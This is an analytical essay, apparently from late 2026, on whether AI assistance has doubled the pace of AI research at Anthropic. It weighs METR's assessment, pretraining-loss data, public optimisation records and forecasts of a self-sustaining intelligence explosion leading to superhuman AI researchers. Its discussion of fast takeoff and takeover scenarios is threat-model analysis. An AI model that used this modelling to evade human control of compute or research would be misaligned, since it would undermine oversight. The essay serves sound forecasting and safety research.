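If only public models are counted, the data could also fit an unchanged trend with a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and one year they gain an extra 8 points because the company switches to a much larger model. Progress that year is about 1.5 times the usual rate, then returns to normal the next year.

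Data on unreleased models helped METR distinguish a jump from a faster trend. Mowshowitz points out that a jump alone no longer explains the data once these models are included, and that the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. But there could have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data well. This seems a sensible reading of the public data, and it would mean that somewhat less than the full 1.9 is likely to last.

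### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

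The 80 percent is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of that rise, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI assistance would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.3 if the true pace is 1.4 and about 2.1 if it is 3, so the uncertainty about the pace greatly affects this estimate too.

Merged code provides a rough check. Combining Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift for the second quarter of 2026 with Greenblatt's weights for labour, experiments and training compute implies that AI assistance made overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. That is reasonably close to 1.7, given the guesswork in both figures. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's code output was only 2.5 times its old level. If progress was already nearly twice as fast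 as before by then, AI could have caused only a small part of the increase.

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a jump in capabilities. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it did not publish the details. It added that the earlier, weaker AI models available to its researchers at the time had not helped significantly.

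METR's interviews show how AI could have mattered more later. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". In October 2026, then, the acceleration came mainly from people working faster with AI.

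In a comment written after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). The comment attributes the faster ECI trend of 2024 to OpenAI, whose reasoning models overtook everyone else's. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration that year. Theirs came in late 2025 and was about the same size, a doubling. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic's might have come from scaling up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

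This argument is hard to dismiss because it explains two similar events with one cause and fits Anthropic's statement that people were responsible for the gains in Mythos Preview. It also raises a question about METR's account. OpenAI's staff use agents heavily too, so if AI assistance doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's ECI trend should have steepened a second time in 2026, but so far it hasn't visibly done so.

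METR's account also requires some luck with timing. If AECI has risen in a fairly straight line since October 2025, as METR's fit assumes, the boost from other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, because a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would fade.

However, the two explanations imply different outcomes once the reinforcement learning boost runs out. Anthropic's newest unreleased models were still on the faster trend in October 2026, a year after it began. METR also saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not see.

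Outsiders cannot weigh that evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

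Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence for the claimed cause. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent figure.

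### Anthropic's threshold of two

The size of the speed-up also matters because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, depends on it. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

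A rule of this kind addresses a criticism METR made in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report. METR objected that the company had considered the danger of fully automated research but missed the possibility of a large acceleration before that point. If METR had had no other evidence, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered February to July and kept the risk from automated research at "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to reveal further progress.

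The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

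In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic had already met it.

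An estimate of 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2 when reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Both a company that wants to stay below such a threshold and a critic who wants to show that the company has crossed it can therefore nearly always find an analysis that supports them. The threshold would be more useful if Anthropic had fixed the method in advance.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

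A measure that reinforcement learning does not affect would help distinguish between the two explanations. In November 2026, OpenAI published such a measure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to use it as a common basis for safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared measures was more urgent.

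The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that did come next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

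*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten. If OpenAI used natural logarithms to calculate the loss, the typical probability of the right continuation grew by 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

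Standard scaling laws suggest that progress on this measure should slow down. They describe the loss as a fixed minimum plus a remainder that shrinks by the same fraction each time effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows tenfold. If the remainder is 1 and shrinks by a tenth every year, the loss falls by 0.1 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third.

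The same laws are a reason to doubt that faster research alone explains the break. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If it had been doubling each year, it would now have to grow 128-fold (2^7) a year. If it had been growing fivefold, it would now have to grow about 78,000-fold, which is absurd. The figures make sense only if the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretrained models had barely been growing before 2026.

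A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) describes how that could have happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied this human research in a few larger training runs in quick succession. On this account, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and AI assistance need not have contributed much.

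Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thought that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggested this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared directly.

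The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader measures, the ECI and METR's own capability index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and improvements in this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, as with GPT-4o and o3. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better reasoning and its recent progress more from pretraining, the index could rise steadily while the loss bends sharply.

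This is only a hypothesis, but it shows how misleading either measure can be by itself. Loss would have missed most of OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and may exaggerate an acceleration in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure with METR's own tests.

### Public records of optimisation

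If AI speeds up research inside the companies, it should also help outsiders working on similar problems. In August 2026, METR collected public records of progress on many kinds of problems and checked whether the pace had changed around January 2026. It used agents to gather and analyse the data, and warned that some mistakes probably remained.

The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 between January and late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found this harder to measure.

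Seven records of optimisation, the kind of problem most like AI research, showed no clear acceleration:

- **NanoGPT speedrun.** Five records credited AI, but they made up a fairly small share of the total gain. Progress had been regular since September 2025 after a slow start to that year, possibly with some help from AI that nobody mentioned.
- **CIFAR-10 speedrun.** In this contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent. That is not an unusually large step by the contest's standards.
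- **Stockfish.** This chess program has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Only one accepted change credited a language model, and it made the program 0.6 percent faster.
- **Gurobi.** Four yearly versions of this commercial solver for planning problems, from 2022 to 2025, made it about 1.4 times as fast in total. The last of them contributed only 0.6 percent.
- **MIPLIB.** New solutions to this public library of planning problems peaked in late 2019 and early 2020.
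- **Hutter Prize.** Nobody had improved the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The best proven exponent, which describes how the work grows with the size of the tables being multiplied, had fallen by only 0.0024 in six steps since 2010, to about 2.3713.

METR called the result something of a puzzle. By January 2026, researchers had improved on the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Several AI companies had also announced efficiency gains made with their own tools.

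The matrix-multiplication record was out of date within three months. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, reports that OpenAI published a faster AI-generated method in October and added a proof in November that the exponent is exactly 2.25. The drop to 2.25 is about fifty times as large as the previous six steps combined. The result concerns very large matrices and does not necessarily make any AI model cheaper to train. But it shows that a flat public record is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do a few months later.

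These records are also too sparse to reveal a doubling of pace. A contest that normally produces two records a year should produce about 1.2 from January to early August, or 2.3 if the pace doubled. Even at the faster pace, there is about a one in three chance of seeing no more than one. Some of the series barely cover 2026. Gurobi's last release, for example, was in 2025. METR was looking for changes as dramatic as those in computer security, and its survey is good evidence only against changes of that size.

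Secrecy could account for part of the remaining gap. METR considers it plausible that AI companies are finding efficiency gains at a growing rate without disclosing them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions implies that it has something to hide from competitors, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described a few such gains in passing. The companies also restrict what outsiders can do. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that make it less useful for building frontier language models, so hobbyists have had weaker help than Anthropic's own staff. But secrecy is a convenient explanation, because it would fit any lack of public progress.

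Other differences probably matter too. People have spent far more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on speeding up chess programs. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, which few hobbyists would pay. The public contests also fix the hardware, the data and the goal, and enthusiasts have been improving the entries for years. A company can generate new training data, invent new exercises for reinforcement learning or test ideas on a larger cluster, and the public would see the result only as a better model. A company's models could therefore improve twice as fast while progress on mature optimisation problems stayed the same.

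### Forecasts made in advance

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Comparing these expectations with the 2026 figures requires keeping track of what each number refers to.

| Date | Who | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 | Effect of AI on algorithmic progress |
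| Forecast for 2026 | Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 | Speed-up during the year |
| February 2026 | Amodei | 1.15 to 1.2 | Total speed-up from coding models |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Speed-up |
| November 2026 | METR | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Pace of Anthropic's progress, all causes |

Greenblatt's forecast looks too low, though by less than the table suggests. METR's central figures imply that AI progressed about 1.7 times as fast, but its estimate that includes all developers implies about 1.3 times, the top of his range. His forecast would be correct on the most cautious reading of the benchmark data.

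AI 2027's forecast was better. Its multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. Under Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, an overall factor of 1.7 means that algorithms improve about twice as fast. Cotra's slightly different assumptions give a range of two to three times. AI 2027 gives no figure for October 2026, but interpolating smoothly between the two dates for which it gives figures yields about 2.5.

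Mowshowitz calls METR's result several months ahead of AI 2027. On a like-for-like comparison, the result is closer to being on schedule, but the uncertainty covers a lead or a delay of several months. Either way, AI 2027 described the size of the early speed-up more accurately than most cautious forecasts, although many readers considered the scenario extreme in 2025. The AI 2027 team had become less optimistic about early speed-ups by December 2025, shortly after Anthropic's pace began to pick up.

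AI 2027 was much less accurate about how long a task AI can handle in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of the task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. AI 2027's trend put that length at more than 110 times what either company had observed. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizon were 33 times the observed length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The gap grew between June and October, when OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

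Part of the gap comes from the conversion, because Naam compares real work with extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured directly. Real tasks also come with vague instructions and depend on unwritten knowledge. But the comparison matters for any estimate based on AECI, which measures performance on tasks with clear answers. If Naam is right, Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks while the length of the research projects they can finish without help grows much more slowly.

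## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's assessment suggests, the faster takeover scenarios need the pace to keep rising. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) contrasts a one-time jump to twice the old pace with a speed-up that grows from 2 times to 4 and then 8. Linch thinks the one-time jump could still bring AI that surpasses people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029, while further speed-ups make 2027 plausible. The dates are close, but the last stretch before them could take years after a one-time jump and only months if the speed-up keeps growing.

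### When each improvement pays for the next

Good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, and a company stops hiring people and buying chips. Any extra effort must then come from better AI.

- If each doubling of efficiency lets AI raise the company's total effort 1.3 times, each doubling takes 1.5/1.3, or 1.15, times as long as the last. After a first doubling of six months, the second takes seven months and the tenth takes 22.
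- If AI raises effort 1.8 times, each doubling takes 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, times as long. The second takes five months and the tenth about five weeks.

Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Bostrom's equation likewise compares the effort available with the difficulty of the work.

A loop that fails this test can still speed up progress a great deal. In this example, the tenth doubling would take 22 months with help from AI and 19 years without it.

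The speed-up from a new model fades if later models add nothing. If the model doubles the company's effort, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, but the one after takes 6.75 months, which is slower than the original six. AI companies have so far avoided such a slowdown by adding people and chips every year, but that growth only maintained the old pace. To stay at twice the old pace, a company must either expand faster than before or get increasing help from AI.

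### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop by multiplying three effects. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

| Effect | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How fast efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort | About 1, because both roughly tripled each year |
| Response of effort to capability | How much research effort each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds | Almost no direct evidence |
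| Response of capability to efficiency | How many index points a gain in efficiency adds | About 4.5 points per doubling |

A return of 1 means that each doubling of efficiency takes twice the effort of the last. Each doubling makes AI about 4.5 points more capable, so for the speed-up to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double the company's research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

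Nobody has measured how much a point adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear benefit for engineers in early 2025, and Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that span, as Anthropic's staff poll suggested, each point added about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only what people get done, while total research effort includes experiments. With the labour weight of 0.55 that Kwa used, a fourfold uplift multiplies total effort by only 2.1, or about 5 percent per point.

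On these figures, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. But the threshold depends heavily on the return to research. In the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If effort still only tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, which is between the two estimates of the current value. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

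The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true value to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote in a paper on a possible intelligence explosion that productivity gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Their assessment relies on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

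### How an acceleration could fizzle out

A loop can pass the test for a while and then fail it. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the training process, and those parts matter less as their share of the total cost falls. There may also be a limit to how much they can improve. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". METR's speedrun experiment is consistent with it, because agents quickly found cheap improvements and then got little from further spending.

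Shortages of human judgement, chips for experiments, chips to run the AI researchers, or training data could have the same effect. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies already get around this in mathematics and coding by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. This approach is less promising in biology, where the check may be a slow laboratory experiment.

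Training compute could be a different kind of limit. Since the biggest past improvements helped mainly large models, even a highly capable automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips might find methods it cannot benefit from. Cunningham and colleagues have a good reply, which is that researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit small computers because their computers kept getting bigger. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for those methods.

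The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop only needs AI to get better at AI research, so models could improve very quickly at optimising code and proving theorems but slowly at running a business. This would be less dangerous if it stayed narrow, but it could also lead to a method that lets models learn new skills from very little data.

Politics could also be an obstacle. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. None of these obstacles looks decisive to the two authors from METR, who wrote in its July note that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

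Revenue from better AI could also strengthen the loop by buying more chips and data, although this takes longer than changing an algorithm. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy with full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, but the simulation shows that gains outside AI research can help the loop overcome diminishing returns.

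### If AI did all the software research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Software that is twice as efficient could then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling efficiency requires less than a doubling of researchers, each doubling is quicker than the last. To assess whether this condition holds, they compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster. Eth and Davidson concluded that the first systems to automate AI development completely could produce dramatically better ones within months.

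Chan and colleagues quantify this case. They call the return to research *r*, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the averages across the three areas, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

The estimates of *r* are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent intervals include values below 1, and one goes down to 0.38. The estimates use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. They also cover years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the added computing power. On the other hand, most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including those would raise *r*.

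The calculation also leaves out the need for experiments. In the example with a requirement of 1.5, doubling the workforce would be more than enough if labour were the only input. But if labour has a weight of 0.55 and the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, doubling labour raises total effort only 1.46 times, slightly less than required. Full automation would still make research much faster at first, even if the acceleration then faded.

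### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that METR's finding implies a far larger effect on researchers than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms must account for the entire gain. If they normally provide about two thirds of progress, they must now be improving around 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3, because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.
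2. **From algorithms to researchers.** Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. This assumes that extra labour can keep making up for limited experiments.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to provide more help each month just to maintain the doubled pace. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

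Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would get in one another's way.

The first step depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures imply, algorithms improve about twice as fast and the initial uplift is about 4, the bottom of Cotra's range. If AI made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the initial uplift is about 2.

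The formula in the second step matters even more. If labour substitutes poorly for compute, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.55 on labour, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes 11 times the labour, and no amount of labour could make them improve 2.5 times as fast. Either the compute bottleneck is milder than these values imply, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

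The size of the last adjustment is a judgement. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times the effort of the one before, a single doubling beyond the old trend raises the labour required by a factor of 2.25 at equal weights. This raises the range from 4 to 9 to 9 to 20. Given the earlier steps, Cotra's 10 is therefore on the cautious side.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. This is only weak support, because such self-reports have been unreliable. Kwa used merged code to estimate an uplift of 2.8 for the second quarter of 2026. Newer models could have raised it since then, but probably not from 2.8 to 10 in a few months.

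Even a tenfold uplift would not prove that the loop sustains itself. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing a rise of about 29 AECI points a year. If the whole uplift came during one year at that rate, each point added about 8 percent to labour, and less to total research effort. That is below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent, assuming a point means the same on both indexes. But if most of the uplift came in the last few months, the latest points added much more than the average.

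Cotra then extrapolates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further and their faster work producing better AI sooner. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and the doubled pace alone does not establish that the acceleration will compound.

Tom Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same finding in *Updates from METR report* (2026), where he considers each link in the loop separately. He now thinks more capable AI adds much more research labour than he previously believed. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort, because a doubled pace rules out the most extreme compute bottleneck but not one that caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also thinks research effort may produce somewhat more progress than he expected.

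By Davidson's reasoning, anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration must explain it in some other way. Unless the company hired faster or added experiment compute faster, research itself must have become more productive, and that would strengthen the loop too. Davidson still says that it "could go either way".

### The case for losses

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but argues that friction at every stage will prevent a fast takeoff.

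One source of friction is that agents work best when they have a single score to improve, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He recalls similar hype during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but says the software never changed his job.

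Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, so the extra agents increasingly repeat each other. Finally, people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he doubts they will let AI use those chips for unsupervised experiments.

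He bases these points on the "complexity brake", an idea from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. As evidence, he cites a study which found that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence for a claim about AI, since the number of patents is a poor measure of their value.

Lambert's point about parallel agents is much stronger. It fits the repetition that Si and colleagues found in AI-generated ideas and the way METR's agents ran out of improvements. OpenAI's data don't yet test it at scale, because an average of 3.1 workdays of agent time per human workday is about what Lambert would call a comfortable number of agents. A real test would check whether the heaviest users, who spend more than ten times as much on AI as the median researcher, also learn much more.

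But losses alone do not stop a loop from accelerating. In the example where AI multiplies effort by 1.8 and the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much effort, a company could lose a sixth of its total effort in every round without slowing down. Lambert shows convincingly that friction exists, but he does not estimate whether it is large enough to bring the loop below the threshold. His view that easy gains come first is also consistent with a large one-time speed-up, and he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step.

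### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had become more cautious in 2025, but it moved its forecasts earlier within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, a company would then choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

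The biggest reason for the change was the 1.7-fold speed-up that they derived from METR's figures. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
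| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress alone causes an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth is then less steep.

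Nearly all of these methods use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so they agree more than independent evidence would. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Lifland and colleagues thought the model was more likely to be wrong, but they were not sure what was wrong with it and warned that they had written the update quickly.

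Several of the simple methods assume no further acceleration from automation, so a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 requires only that the current pace continue. If much of that pace came from a temporary boost, such as Anthropic's scaling up of reinforcement learning, it would arrive later. The feedback loop matters much more after this milestone, because a rapid move to superintelligence requires each generation of AI researchers to speed up the next.

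Other forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That prediction is about autonomy, so it could come true without lasting acceleration.

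### Telling the two apart

More data could distinguish a one-time gain from a compounding loop, if companies measured the right things over time:

| Series | After a one-time gain | In a compounding loop |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | A steeper line that stays straight or flattens | A line that keeps getting steeper |
| Researcher uplift per index point | Stays below the threshold or falls | Rises above the threshold and stays there |
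| Time per doubling of efficiency, adjusted for growth in staff and chips | Lengthens again | Keeps getting shorter |

The capability score is the easiest to obtain but the hardest to interpret. METR fitted AECI with two straight lines, so the data since October 2025 are compatible with either column. If the speed-up grew from 2 to 4, the score would rise by about 60 points a year, which would be obvious. If it grew only to 2.5, the score would rise by about 38 points a year, which is within METR's current margin of error. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which would make small changes even less likely to show up.

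Measuring uplift per point would be more informative, because it directly tests the least certain link. A company could randomly assign research projects to its newest model or the previous one and compare the results. Nobody would have to work without AI, so this would avoid the problem that ruined METR's second coding trial. The difference between successive models may be small, so the trial would need many projects or models several generations apart.

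Calculating the adjusted doubling time would require companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures and suggest an easier first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This measures how quickly AI is taking over the work, but not whether the speed-up feeds on itself, because the share could reach 100 percent in a feedback loop that accelerates or one that dies out.
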